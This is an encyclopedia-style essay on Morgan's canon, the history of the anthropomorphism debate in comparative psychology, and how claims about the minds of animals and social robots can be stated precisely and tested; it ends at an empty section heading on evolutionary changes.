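# Anthropomorphism and Morgan's Canon: Judging Claims about the Minds of Animals and Social Robots

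## Morgan's canon and the charge of anthropomorphism

Morgan's canon is a rule of method in comparative psychology, the study of the minds and behaviour of different species. It forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) first stated the rule in 1892. Psychologists have cited it for more than a century as a protection against anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, here mental states, to something that is not human. The word is neutral, since an anthropomorphic claim about a dog may be true. Much the same problem of evidence now arises with social robots, which engineers build to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or facial expression.

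Morgan's best-known example concerns his fox terrier, Tony, who used to let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to swing open. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan granted that an observer might well suppose that the dog saw clearly what he wanted and how to get it. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reprints a version of the passage in which Morgan wrote out the thoughts such an observer might imagine in the dog, beginning with why the gate stays shut and the answer that the latch holds it. A visitor who saw the trick once would have had little reason to doubt that interpretation.

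Morgan had watched Tony learn the trick from the beginning. The gate had iron bars five or six inches apart, with a low railed wall on either side. At first Tony ran up and down the wall for three or four minutes at a time, pushing his head between the bars in different places to look at the road. He took no special interest in the gate, although he had gone through it many times and could have seen Morgan lift the latch. Eventually he happened to put his head out beneath the latch and lifted it. He pulled back and began looking out somewhere else, then noticed the gate swinging open and bolted. From that day Morgan left the gate for the dog to open. Tony tried fewer and fewer wrong gaps, but he needed nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before he went straight to the right one.

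The slowness matters because a dog that had grasped what the latch did should have gone back to it on the next outing, while a dog that was only learning to associate looking out at one spot with getting into the road would make fewer mistakes each time. Morgan described roughly the second pattern, though he gave no count of the errors. He concluded that Tony never had "the faintest notion of how or why" looking out there led to the road. In a later book, *The Animal Mind*, Morgan retold the story a little more carefully. He had once written that the dog did not even seem to be trying to get out, but he now allowed that Tony had, in some sense, wanted to reach the road from the start and lacked only the means. He also mentioned that no quantity of biscuits could teach the dog to lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head. He wanted readers to learn from the case that any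 passer-by could see the outcome, but that a single observation, however exact, is not enough to interpret it.

Psychologists call what Morgan saw associative learning, which means learning that two events, or an action and its result, go together. Morgan himself called it "intelligence" and kept "reason" for behaviour that an animal guides by grasping how means relate to ends. Reason is the "higher" (more sophisticated) mental process here and associative learning the "lower" (less sophisticated) one, though how to rank such processes is disputed. If Morgan was right, the visitor who credited Tony with reason made an over-attribution, which means crediting an animal or machine with a mental state it lacks. Under-attribution is the opposite mistake of denying an animal or machine a mental state it has, and some authors call it anthropodenial or anthropectomy.

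A ball game gave Morgan better evidence than the gate. He threw a rubber ball into a corner so that it glanced off the left-hand wall, and after a few days Tony had learned to take a short cut to meet it. Then Morgan threw it against the right-hand wall. Tony raced off to the left and searched for eleven minutes without finding the ball. Once he had learned the short cut to the right, Morgan went back to the left-hand wall, and the dog went wrong again. Up to his death, Tony never learned to connect the direction of the throw with the direction of the rebound. At the gate, a dog with understanding and a dog with a habit would have ended up doing the same thing, but in the corner they would act differently, and Tony acted like the dog with a habit.

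### Romanes and the anecdotes

The visitor's inference resembles much of the evidence Victorian naturalists had. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution implied some continuity between human and animal minds, and his protégé George Romanes set out to document it. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich describe in *Building a science of animal minds* how Romanes filled his *Animal Intelligence* (1882) mostly with anecdotes, on species from amoebae to great apes. Correspondents sent him chance observations, he found others in the scientific literature, and he added some of his own.

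In an 1886 article, Morgan complained that the witnesses mixed observation with inference. In one of Romanes's reports, an orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was otherwise too short to help it reach a key. The witness added that the animal recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". Morgan said that the untying was a fact, but the recognising was an inference that another witness might not have drawn. A witness who reports in this way assumes what a psychologist would want to find out.

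Romanes and Morgan also classified behaviour differently. Romanes defined reason as the intentional fitting of means to ends, with conscious knowledge of how the one leads to the other, yet he counted every case of an individual learning from experience as reason. He therefore thought that a dog that learns to allow for the current when it swims across a river has a concept of the current and its effects. Morgan pointed out that the dog might have learned only that going in at one spot ends in mud and that going in further upstream ends at a good landing place. By 1890 he had recognised a large class of learning that falls short of reason. This distinction was arguably a bigger contribution than the canon, because without it there would be no lower explanation of the latch to prefer.

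Romanes was less credulous than his reputation suggests. Critics faulted him for citing a Mrs Hutton, who reported that ants had killed some of their fellows for running off without doing their share of the digging. In *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, Thomas (1998) argues that Romanes cited her only because she had seen ants bury other ants. Romanes himself explained the burials as an instinct that natural selection had favoured because it improved hygiene. But he usually printed such reports word for word, without distancing himself from the witness's interpretation, and Thomas accepts that he sometimes went too far, as when he credited cats with mechanical understanding because they could open latches.

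### Morgan's own method

For some years Morgan thought the difficulty could not be overcome. In the 1886 article he argued that we know other minds only by looking into our own and reasoning by analogy, and that we can check the result by talking to people but not to animals. He compared studying animal minds to doing astronomy with mirrors of unknown curvature, and advised psychologists to study habits and activities rather than motives. Romanes objected that the same argument would rule out a science of the human mind. Morgan changed his position within a few years, and by 1894 he was explaining how to study animal minds, which he had once called unprofitable.

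Morgan still took the human mind as the starting point for interpreting animals. In the third chapter of his *Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he asks the reader to imagine a chronometer with a mind, which studies other timepieces but cannot open them. It would suppose that they all run on mainsprings, since it has never met a pendulum or a falling weight. People are in the same position when they interpret animals, because each person is directly acquainted with only one mind. Morgan therefore called the comparative psychologist's work "doubly inductive". The psychologist uses observation to establish what the animal does and how it came to do it, and disciplined introspection to establish what mental processes there are and how they work. Only then can the psychologist interpret the first set of findings in terms of the second. Morgan thought a rough reading of animals in human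 terms was good enough for farmers and kennel-keepers, but not necessarily for science.

Morgan wrote the most famous warning against anthropomorphism, but he thought that some anthropomorphism was unavoidable. His canon, which he stated in 1894, regulates it: "In no case may we interpret an action" as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" will account for it.

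Morgan based the rule on evolution. He described three ways to compare a dog's mind with a human's. On the "method of levels", the dog has the lower human faculties much as they are but lacks the highest. On the "method of uniform reduction", it has every human faculty, scaled down. On the "method of variation", each faculty may be stronger than in humans, weaker or missing, depending on what the animal's way of life has required. Morgan thought the method of variation was the most likely to be right, the least anthropomorphic and the hardest to apply. He held that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so a given species may not have evolved a particular higher faculty, and nobody should assume it has without good reason.

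Morgan expected two objections. The first was that the rule is ungenerous to animals. He replied that we can favour the more generous of two readings only if we already know that the creature is capable of both, as we do with our neighbours, and that with animals this is the point in dispute. The second was that reason is often the simpler explanation. Morgan granted this but denied that it mattered, because "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Divine creation is a simpler explanation of living things than evolution, and a sudden crack in the earth is a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than slow erosion by a river. In Tony's case, a single act of understanding is a much simpler explanation than a dozen outings of trial and error, but only because it assumes that the dog has a more complicated mind, and Morgan wanted evidence for that assumption.

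Morgan made two changes to the canon in the 1903 edition. He reworded it in terms of "psychological processes" because he had come to regret the word "faculty", which suggested separate compartments of the mind. He also added, to prevent misreadings of its scope, that the canon "by no means excludes" a higher explanation where there is "independent evidence of the occurrence of these higher processes" in the animal. If someone had shown by other means that Tony could grasp how a tool produces its effect, the canon would not have ruled out saying that he understood the latch. The canon is therefore much weaker than its reputation. It rules out crediting an animal with a higher process only when the sole evidence is one performance that a lower process could have produced.

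Morgan applied the canon in a dispute over a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery almost every morning and each time lost it in a drain at the end. One day the dog ignored the curve, ran straight to the drain, and caught the rabbit when it arrived. Andrew Wilson, who reported the story, thought the dog had concluded that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan answered that the sight of the rabbit could simply have reminded the dog of the drain, and that the canon made it "imperative" to accept this reading. L. T. Hobhouse, who had run his own experiments on animals, also rejected the geometrical explanation, but he thought Morgan's alternative left too much out. A dog does not want to catch a drain, he argued, so it must have expected the rabbit to be there shortly. Morgan replied that such an expectation was what he had meant by intelligence. Hobhouse's objection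 was still useful because it showed how much Morgan's lower process included: expectations, desires, and the use of past experience in a new situation.

### What historians think the rule was for

Radick (2000), in *Morgan’s canon, Garner’s phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason*, traces the canon to the Oxford philologist Friedrich Max Müller's doctrine that there is no reason without language and that only humans have either. Morgan had accepted this doctrine since 1882, and on Radick's account he introduced the canon because he thought animals, having no language, probably had no reason. In August 1893 Morgan suddenly described his denial of animal reason as "merely an opinion" that he might drop before the year was out. Radick connects this with the American naturalist Richard Garner, who was then in the Congo and had announced that he would record the speech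 of gorillas and chimpanzees on an Edison phonograph. If apes turned out to talk, Müller's doctrine would support the view that apes can reason. The following year Morgan defended the canon on evolutionary grounds, without appealing to language.

The threat came to nothing because Garner never obtained a phonograph for the journey and came home to accusations of fraud. Radick's case rests largely on timing. Morgan knew of Garner, having reviewed his book on monkey speech in 1892, but there is no sign that the two ever met, and the 1893 sentences that Radick quotes do not mention Garner. The link with Müller is much better documented.

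Fitzpatrick and Goodrich read the canon as above all a demand for experiments. They emphasise the role of T. Mann Jones, a little-known amateur who wrote to Morgan after 1890 to dispute the claim that young birds are born knowing things. Morgan tested this by hatching chicks in an incubator in his study. The chicks pecked from the start, but they had to practise before they could seize food neatly, and they learned to avoid nasty caterpillars only by tasting them. A skill that looks like instinct or reason may be something else, and the way to find out is to watch it develop. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich also noticed an ambiguity that most readers had missed. Morgan used the canon in some passages to withhold judgement and in others, like the one about the rabbit, to choose the lower explanation. They concede that he preferred lower explanations but do not think this was his main message. That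 seems right about the book as a whole, though "imperative" is hard to read as a request for more data.

Thomas is mainly concerned with how later writers misrepresented Morgan. He finds two errors in the textbooks and blames Edwin Boring's widely read history of psychology (1929) for spreading both. The first is that the canon is a law of parsimony, a rule to choose the simplest explanation, which Morgan's own words contradict. The second is that Morgan aimed the canon at Romanes. Against this, Thomas quotes Morgan's warm tributes when Romanes died in 1894, including praise for his "patient collection of data". The tributes are weaker evidence than the passage on simplicity, because people can admire a friend and still think his method inadequate. In the *Introduction*, Morgan wrote that careful study would teach psychologists more than "a thousand anecdotes". Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, who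 also know the tributes, believe that Romanes was at least partly the target.

### From a rule about minds to a ban on them

Edward Thorndike, who began his experiments at Harvard soon after Morgan lectured there in 1896, put hungry cats into cramped wooden boxes that opened when the animal pulled a loop, pressed a lever or stood on a platform. The cats clawed about until they happened to make the right movement, and over many trials they stopped making the useless ones. In some cases Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. The cats learned this too, although licking had no physical effect on the door, and over time the lick became a very slight movement. Thorndike plotted the time each escape took, which turned the kind of learning history Morgan had recorded at the gate into a curve. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) called these studies the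 first "deliberate and extended application" of experiment to animal psychology.

Morgan welcomed the work with reservations. He said the curves did not support the idea that the cats reasoned, but that a starving kitten in a cramped box, with the bolt out of sight, had hardly had a fair chance to show reason if it had any. He wanted experiments that could show either that an animal reasoned or that it did not.

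American psychologists adopted Morgan's low estimate of animals more readily than his reservations. Margaret Washburn's 1908 textbook compared the canon to tipping a boat to one side because somebody is pulling on the other. The pull is the human habit of finding human thoughts everywhere. She called the canon the best safeguard short of giving up the study of animals' mental life. Behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour, did give up that study, and many writers came to see Morgan as its forerunner. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich reject this view of the mature Morgan, and his texts support them. The canon compares one mental process with another, and Morgan held that even the lower of the two, learning from experience, always involves consciousness. Once psychologists discarded introspection, they had no scale for ranking mental processes, and the preference for the lower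 process became a preference for explanations without any mental terms. Morgan might have approved of this in 1886. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, argues that psychologists stretched the rule to cases for which Morgan never meant it, and that its wide acceptance has led them to interpret animals too mechanistically and so to attribute too little mental life to them.

Research on animal cognition later reopened questions that the ban had closed. In a classic 1980 study, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played three different alarm calls to vervet monkeys in Kenya, and took the monkeys' responses as evidence that the calls classify predators and carry meaning. Radick notes the irony that the study used playback much as Garner had. Mental terms are now ordinary in the field, but the canon has survived. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that most people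 today read it as a principle of parsimony, the reading Morgan disowned, while others treat it as a check on anthropomorphic bias. It adds that many philosophers want to restrict or drop the canon. The same entry cites a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, who do not appear to think that the canon draws a line between associative and cognitive processes, although the published debate often assumes it does.

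Someone who meets a social robot is in much the same position as the visitor at the gate. They see the robot turn towards a speaker, pause and nod, but they do not see whether an engineer scripted this behaviour, a learning system acquired it in training, or a hidden person is working the controls. They can err by crediting the robot with an understanding it lacks or by dismissing one that it has.

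## Stating exactly what is being attributed

A robotic vacuum cleaner is working in the hall when its battery light comes on. It heads for its docking station in the kitchen, and someone watching says that the robot wants to recharge. Datteri (2026) uses a machine like this as his main example in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*. The remark could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

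The speaker may mean only that the robot drives to its dock when its charge is low. This is a behavioural claim, which anyone can check by watching the robot or reading its log often enough to rule out coincidence.

A stronger, predictive claim is that treating the robot as if it wanted to recharge is a good way to predict what it will do next. To support this claim, we have to show that the as-if reading predicts better than a simpler rule, such as "when the light comes on, the robot drives to the kitchen". Both predict correctly while the dock is in the kitchen. Suppose someone moves the dock to the bedroom and lets the robot map the flat again. If the robot then heads for the bedroom when the light comes on, only the as-if reading has predicted correctly.

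In a functional claim, "wanting to recharge" names a functional state, which is an internal state of the robot defined by what causes it and what it does. The claim does not imply that the robot feels the state. Low charge causes the state, which interrupts the cleaning and works with the stored map to select a route, and a full battery ends it. An engineer could test this by feeding the controller a false low reading while the battery is full, to see whether the robot leaves the carpet half cleaned and finds its dock from wherever it is. Animals have no code to read, so psychologists must infer such states from how behaviour changes across many situations. A functional claim can be false even where the predictive claim is true. If a hidden person is steering the robot, an observer may predict its behaviour very well by supposing that it wants to recharge, even though the person has the want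 and the robot does not.

The speaker may also mean that the robot feels something when its battery runs low, perhaps something like hunger. Good forecasts and tests with false battery readings would not establish this claim. Establishing it would require a theory of which systems have experiences, some reason to trust that theory beyond the human case, and evidence that the robot meets the theory's conditions. Because experts disagree so deeply about consciousness in AI systems, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) sets the question aside and considers only states such as belief and desire.

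### The intentional stance

The predictive claim is based on a well-known theory by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what a system does. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) applies them to robots. From the physical stance, a person relies on cause and effect and expects a ball to fall when it rolls off a table. From the design stance, a person assumes that the system does what it was built to do, as a machine operator does when pressing a button. From the intentional stance, a person treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires.

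Datteri quotes Dennett's instructions for the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire. The observer then predicts that the system will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For the vacuum cleaner in the hall, this means attributing to it the beliefs that its battery is low and that the dock is in the kitchen, and a desire to recharge. A rational agent with those beliefs and that desire would drive to the kitchen. An owner who reasons this way and remembers leaving a bin in front of the dock will go and move the bin.

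The owner need not think that the robot has any of these beliefs. Dennett described beliefs and desires as "idealised fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus", and the predictions are the same whether or not the person making them thinks the beliefs and desires are real. But he did not want readers to conclude that beliefs are merely convenient. Shevlin points out that, for Dennett, the intentional stance succeeds because it picks out "real patterns" that an observer would otherwise miss. Jerry Fodor, Dennett's best-known opponent on this, held that beliefs and desires are distinct structures inside the system that cause its behaviour. On Fodor's view, a robot could behave just as if it wanted to recharge without having that desire.

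The intentional stance also leaves more unspecified than its users tend to notice. Dennett declined to define rationality, and Datteri argues that assuming a robot is rational yields no precise prediction without a list of its possible actions and a way to score their results. For example, the assumption alone doesn't settle whether a robot vacuum with 10 per cent of its charge left should finish the last square metre of carpet before recharging. Datteri adds that people can attribute desires to a robot without expecting it to act rationally on them. A pedestrian might think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her and still step back from the crossing. Anyone making a predictive claim therefore has to state what they expect the robot to do in a given case.

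### What an attribution commits people to

Researchers who study how people interact with robots often say that a person can attribute a belief to a robot without taking a position on whether the robot really has it. In an earlier article, Datteri doubted that this makes sense. He asked what makes it true that John attributes a mental state to a robot. John's saying so is neither sufficient nor necessary, since he might not mean it, or might keep the thought to himself. His actions don't settle the question either, because he could think that the robot wanted to kill him and still stand perfectly still. Datteri's answer is that John attributes the state if and only if he believes that the robot has it. But in that case, he already takes the state to be real. People can say things figuratively, but it is hard to see what it would mean to believe something figuratively.

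This leaves Dennett's procedure intact. Someone who adopts the intentional stance only to make a prediction is like a mathematician who assumes a premise to see what follows from it. Datteri calls this accepting a proposition, as opposed to believing it, and concludes that it is not attribution. So the dispute is partly about the meaning of "attribution", and Datteri allows that a different analysis of the term might restore the distinction he rejects. His argument still gives researchers who report that people "attribute" desires to a robot good reason to say whether they mean that people believe the robot has desires or only speak as if it does. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two ordinary people have in mind.

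Datteri also classified the stances people can take towards a robot's mind. A realist believes that the vacuum cleaner really wants to recharge, and everyone else is a non-realist. An eliminativist believes that it has no such desire. A reductionist does not believe in the desire either, but thinks that something non-mental about the robot makes the remark reasonable. An engineer might take this view, knowing that the charge has dropped below the threshold for docking. A fictionalist, such as a parent playing a game with a child, holds that the robot wants to recharge only within the story. An agnostic has no belief either way. Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision to assume mental states in order to explain or predict. It can accompany any of the other stances, even realism.

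The reductionist engineer and someone who makes the functional claim could agree on every fact about how the robot works and disagree only about whether a state that does this job should be called a want. Comparative psychologists have had the same trouble with the word "memory".

### The scrub jays

Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past. Many psychologists think it involves consciously reliving the event. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) noted that this experience has no obvious expression in the behaviour of animals without language. They therefore claimed that the jays have episodic-like memory, meaning that they remember what happened, where and when, but made no claim about what the jays experience.

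Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. In each trial, Clayton and Dickinson gave a bird an ice-cube tray filled with sand and surrounded by a different arrangement of Lego bricks, so that no two trials looked alike. They put a clear cover over half of the tray, and the bird hid one kind of food in the open half. It hid the other kind in the other half 120 hours later, and four hours after that it could search both halves. By then the worms were 124 hours old if the bird had hidden them first, or four hours old if it had hidden them second. One group of jays had learned in training that old worms are rotten. Before the birds searched, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand so that the birds could not find their caches by sight or smell.

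Clayton and Dickinson predicted that these jays would look for worms after the short delay and for peanuts after the long one. Four of the five birds that provided data went first to the worm side after four hours, and all five went first to the peanut side after 124. To check whether jays simply forget worms faster than peanuts, Clayton and Dickinson trained a second group, always replacing the old worms with fresh ones. These birds all went first to the worm side after both delays. A third group learned that worms hidden long ago would be gone, as if another animal had stolen them, and showed no clear preference after the long delay.

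Each part of the claim corresponds to a feature of the experiment. The two foods test for "what", the two halves of the tray for "where" and the two delays for "when", though the birds needed to know only how long ago they had hidden the worms. *Time in mind* describes a further experiment, which showed that the jays were not just going by how familiar each side of the tray seemed. According to *Why might animals remember?*, jays also change where they search when they discover that a food has decayed at an unexpected rate.

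A critic could still object that with only two places to search, a bird that avoids the worms must end up at the peanuts. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, addressed this objection by adding two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. They report the same pattern as before, but only four of their 11 birds completed both tests, too few to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. The claim is also specific enough that a test can count against it. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees given such a task found the rewards by associating them with locations.

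### Whether mental words keep their human meaning

The psychologist Clive Wynne objects that mental terms cannot be separated from their human meaning. If he is right, adding "-like" to "episodic" does not help much. Readers know remembering from their own experience, so they will still imagine a jay thinking back to the afternoon when it buried the worms, whatever definition they have read. It is also unclear why psychologists who want to talk only about what, where and when would use the word "episodic" at all.

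Both sides can find some support in the history of the term "episodic memory". The psychologist Endel Tulving first defined it as storing detailed information about the time and place of a single episode, which is close to the meaning Clayton and Dickinson gave it. He later came to think that this definition left out something essential, and added conscious re-experiencing.

Functionalists reply that mental states such as belief and desire are defined by their role in a larger system. People learned the words for these states from their own case, but the words apply wherever something plays the same role. As a parallel, Shevlin mentions that biologists say vertebrates and many insects both see, even though the light-detecting cells of the two groups respond to light in opposite electrical directions.

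This reply is incomplete until someone specifies the role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares two ways to do so. If the role is defined by how a system is disposed to think and behave, artificial agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires. If it is taken from an empirical theory of human cognition, they may not, because their internal workings are so different from people's. Wynne's worry applies again to the second version, because defining the role this way brings back the human meaning.

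Shevlin suggests that some mental words are more closely tied to their human basis than others. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they can judge accurately whether two objects are the same shape after a rotation. We say they manage without imagery, not that they have a different sort of imagery, so "imagery" must refer partly to a mechanism. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and he counts nausea, pain and emotion among them. He calls belief and desire shallow, since people ascribe them based on stable patterns of behaviour and care less about the mechanism. Wynne's objection is therefore much stronger against "the robot is hungry" than against "the robot wants to recharge".

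*Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* (Bruni, Perconti and Plebe, 2018) offers a more modest defence of mental language, arguing that human experience is a useful source of hypotheses about animals, provided that researchers test the predictions. Even if Wynne is right about mental terms, a researcher can still start from "the jay remembers" and design an experiment with worms and peanuts to test what that predicts.

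Shevlin's three frameworks concern language models, but people could apply any of them to a robot. On the "mindless machines" view, mental descriptions are false and inappropriate. Its supporters often argue that a full account of the algorithm leaves nothing for a mind to explain. Shevlin answers that the same argument would rule out human minds, since brains can also be described at a lower level. On the "mere roleplayers" view, mental descriptions are untrue but useful, as they are with characters in a novel. He objects that an actor's performance makes sense only because the actor has real intentions. He is more sympathetic to a third view, that some systems are "minimal cognitive agents" with limited beliefs and desires that come in degrees.

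Shevlin doubts that the third view should extend to a chess computer, whose "beliefs" concern only the game. A similar doubt seems to apply to a vacuum cleaner with a docking routine. It may have a functional state that counts as a want in a thin sense, but that would tell us little about wanting in people. A social robot that converses using a language model is a harder case.

### Two claims rewritten

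When a dog's owner says, "He knows when I'm coming home," this could mean that the dog goes to the door at about six o'clock, that he hears the car, or that he expects his owner. A testable version would be that by six o'clock the dog expects this particular person and goes to the door because of that expectation, even without any sound from outside. This version does not claim that he misses his owner. To test it, the owner could stay away on some evenings while a camera films the hall, and on others a stranger could come in at six with the owner's key. A dog that expects his owner should go to the door even on the silent evenings, and keep watching it after the stranger comes in. If he goes only when he hears a car, or settles down as soon as anyone arrives, the claim is wrong.

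A visitor to a care home says of the robot in the lobby, "It's always glad to see me." The first question is whether it greets everybody the same way. If it doesn't, a testable version of her claim would be that the robot has stored a record of her, and that recognising her puts it into a state that outlasts the greeting and makes it choose her company over other people's. The staff could send in a stranger wearing her coat, have the visitor herself return in different clothes, and seat her across the room from someone the robot has never met. An engineer could make sure nobody is operating the robot remotely, then delete the record and see whether the preference disappears. If only the smile and the greeting depend on the record, the robot recognises her, but the tests give no reason to call it glad. If the preference also depends on the record, "glad" might do as the name of a functional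 state, but whether the robot feels anything would remain a separate question.

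## Choosing between a higher and a lower explanation

Even a precisely worded claim can have a rival explanation that fits the same observations. In *Simple Minds*, Heyes (2011) uses the example of an experiment in which Horner and colleagues offered six female chimpanzees a bucket of plastic pipes in two colours. If a chimpanzee pulled out a pipe of one colour, the experimenter fed both her and a partner in the next enclosure, but if she pulled out the other colour, only she got food. The chimpanzees had learned what the colours meant just before the test, and each chimpanzee and her partner could see and hear each other through a wire mesh.

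The chimpanzees chose the generous colour more often than the selfish one when a partner was next door, but chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Partners begged, stared at the bucket and poked paper through the mesh more often after a selfish choice, but this pressure did not make the next choice more generous. The choosers were therefore probably not giving in to threats. Horner and colleagues took the results as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others. Heyes reads this as a claim that chimpanzees know and care about what others need.

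She then proposed a lower explanation. The food was banana slices wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Each chimpanzee heard the rustling just before she ate, so she may have come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to like the bell. A selfish choice produced one burst of rustling and a generous choice produced two. With nobody next door, there was never a second burst, so she had no reason to prefer either colour. The chimpanzees would therefore have made the same choices whether they cared about their partners or just liked the sound of the paper.

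### Four versions of the canon

Morgan's canon seems suited to this choice, but psychologists and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions in *Against Morgan's Canon* and rejects all of them.

The prohibitive canon bans mental explanations of animal behaviour altogether. Many behaviourists read Morgan this way, and a researcher who followed them would have to deny that the chimpanzees cared, whatever the evidence. According to Fitzpatrick, the most prominent recent defender of such a ban is Clive Wynne, who does not claim Morgan's authority for it. Fitzpatrick objects that dismissing mental explanations as anthropomorphic assumes that only humans have mental processes, which is a question for research. The ban can't be justified by the fact that nobody can observe a mental state, because nobody can observe a quark directly either. Physicists define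 quarks by what they do, and psychologists can define a scrub jay's memory in the same way. A strict ban would also rule out Heyes's own explanation, because modern theories of associative learning, as she points out, are about memory, attention and inner representations of events.

Most explicit statements of the canon today are of the conservative version, under which a researcher should accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall wrote that without clear evidence of a more complex process, the canon "obliges us to assume" that the animal did not use one. A researcher who agreed would conclude that the chimpanzees liked the rustling. Fitzpatrick's main objection is that nothing in the data supports this conclusion. The researcher would be accepting the lower explanation only because the experiment had failed to separate it from the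 higher one, when she could have stayed neutral. And if the rule is meant to prevent mistakes, it is odd to prevent over-attribution by making under-attribution more likely.

Fitzpatrick uses the term "armchair denialism" for thinking up a possible lower explanation and, on that basis, denying that the animal has the higher process. His example is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued that simpler processes could explain animals' performance in experiments on metacognition, the ability to reason about one's own mental states. Carruthers concluded that for the time being we should refuse to attribute metacognition to animals.

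Carruthers gave the best reason anyone has offered for the conservative canon. He argued that metacognition is demanding and builds on simpler abilities, so it is probably rare, which makes a lower explanation more probable before any data come in. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth has made a similar case for favoring explanations based on simple forms of learning, which are known to be widespread. Fitzpatrick replies that research on metacognition is too young for anyone to know how rare it is. He adds that some researchers doubt whether the standard models of associative learning can explain even ordinary conditioning experiments. And even if metacognition is rare among animals, chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, who certainly have it. Fitzpatrick agrees that a fruit fly's tiny brain is a good reason to doubt that it thinks about its own thoughts, but that reason is specific to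 fruit flies, whereas the canon applies to every species.

He also fears that the conservative canon would discourage discoveries. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing, and during that time a critic could have said that the bees were simply following the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would never have made the discovery if he had accepted the scent explanation at the start. He may be right, but scientists often investigate hypotheses they do not yet accept. The example is therefore a stronger objection to using the canon to choose what to study than to using it to choose what to believe.

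The restraining canon is weaker. A researcher who follows it cannot conclude that the chimpanzees cared while the rustling explanation remains available, but she need not accept the rustling explanation either. Fitzpatrick thinks that many who state the conservative canon really follow this one. He objects first that some versions require researchers to eliminate every other possibility before they accept a higher process, which no experiment in any science can do. Scientists can only make the alternatives implausible. His second objection is that even a more moderate version puts the burden of proof only on those who propose a higher process. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that conditioning could explain everything animals do, although they had little direct evidence for this, and the restraining canon would not have ruled out that assumption.

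This leaves the cautionary canon, which is only a reminder to consider alternative explanations. A lecturer might use it when telling students about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the people around him. Students who had considered the alternatives could still draw any conclusion they liked about Horner's chimpanzees. Fitzpatrick doesn't object to teaching this history, but he complains that students hear much less about the psychologists who wrongly denied that animals had some ability.

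### Whether lower explanations are simpler

Researchers who try to justify the canon often treat it as a case of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Morgan rejected that justification, but it might still be a good one. But an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor*, psychologists have used the razor to defend both the claim that chimpanzees read minds and the denial of that claim.

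If simplicity means a lack of sophistication, the rustling explanation is simpler. A chimpanzee that links a sound with food needs only traces of what she has heard and tasted, while caring about a partner's needs seems to take some general idea of need. But the canon already ranks explanations by sophistication, so calling the lower one simpler in this sense gives someone who doubts that ranking no new reason to accept it.

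A researcher could instead count the steps in each explanation. *Snipping or Editing?* sets out the philosopher Elliott Sober's two models of how a subordinate chimpanzee decides what to do near a dominant one. In the mind-reading model, she observes the dominant's behaviour, forms beliefs about that behaviour, infers something about the dominant's mind, and then acts. The behaviour-reading model leaves out the inference about the mind, so it has one step fewer. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk have defended it by arguing that a mind-reader would need the beliefs about behaviour anyway.

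Counting the links between the steps can reverse the result. Suppose four signs show that the dominant has noticed some food, and the subordinate has four possible responses. If she has no idea what the dominant knows, she may need a separate link from each sign to each response, which makes 16. If all four signs lead to a single belief that the dominant knows about the food, and that belief guides all four responses, she needs only eight. Heyes reports that Sober used the statistical theory of model comparison to reach a similar conclusion, that a hypothesis that includes beliefs about beliefs can have fewer adjustable parameters than one with only ordinary beliefs.

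Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, replies that such simplifications take work of their own. To predict that a diner will take another bite because she is eating, an observer must first recognise that she is eating. That requires taking in details such as how fast she has been taking bites, how much is left on her plate and whether she is still at the table, so the prediction is less simple than it seems. Karin-D'Arcy is right that the abstraction takes work, but a chimpanzee that only reads behaviour has to notice the same four signs, so most of that work is needed under both explanations.

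The choice also depends on what each explanation requires us to assume about past learning. Fitzpatrick points out that an associative explanation can require many assumptions, because the animal must have had the right experiences in the right order. This is not much of a problem in Horner's experiment, since the chimpanzees had heard paper rustle before every slice of banana. But if a wild chimpanzee shared food with a stranger at their first meeting, a defender of the associative explanation might have to assume a history of rewards that nobody had witnessed.

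Heyes lists more kinds of simplicity, such as how easy an explanation is to understand, how often a process has to repeat, and how much the animal has to remember. Associative explanations might be simpler in some of these ways and more complex in others. To justify the canon by simplicity, she argues, its defenders would have to show that lower explanations are consistently simpler in one way, and that this way matters more than the rest.

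### Counting evolutionary changes

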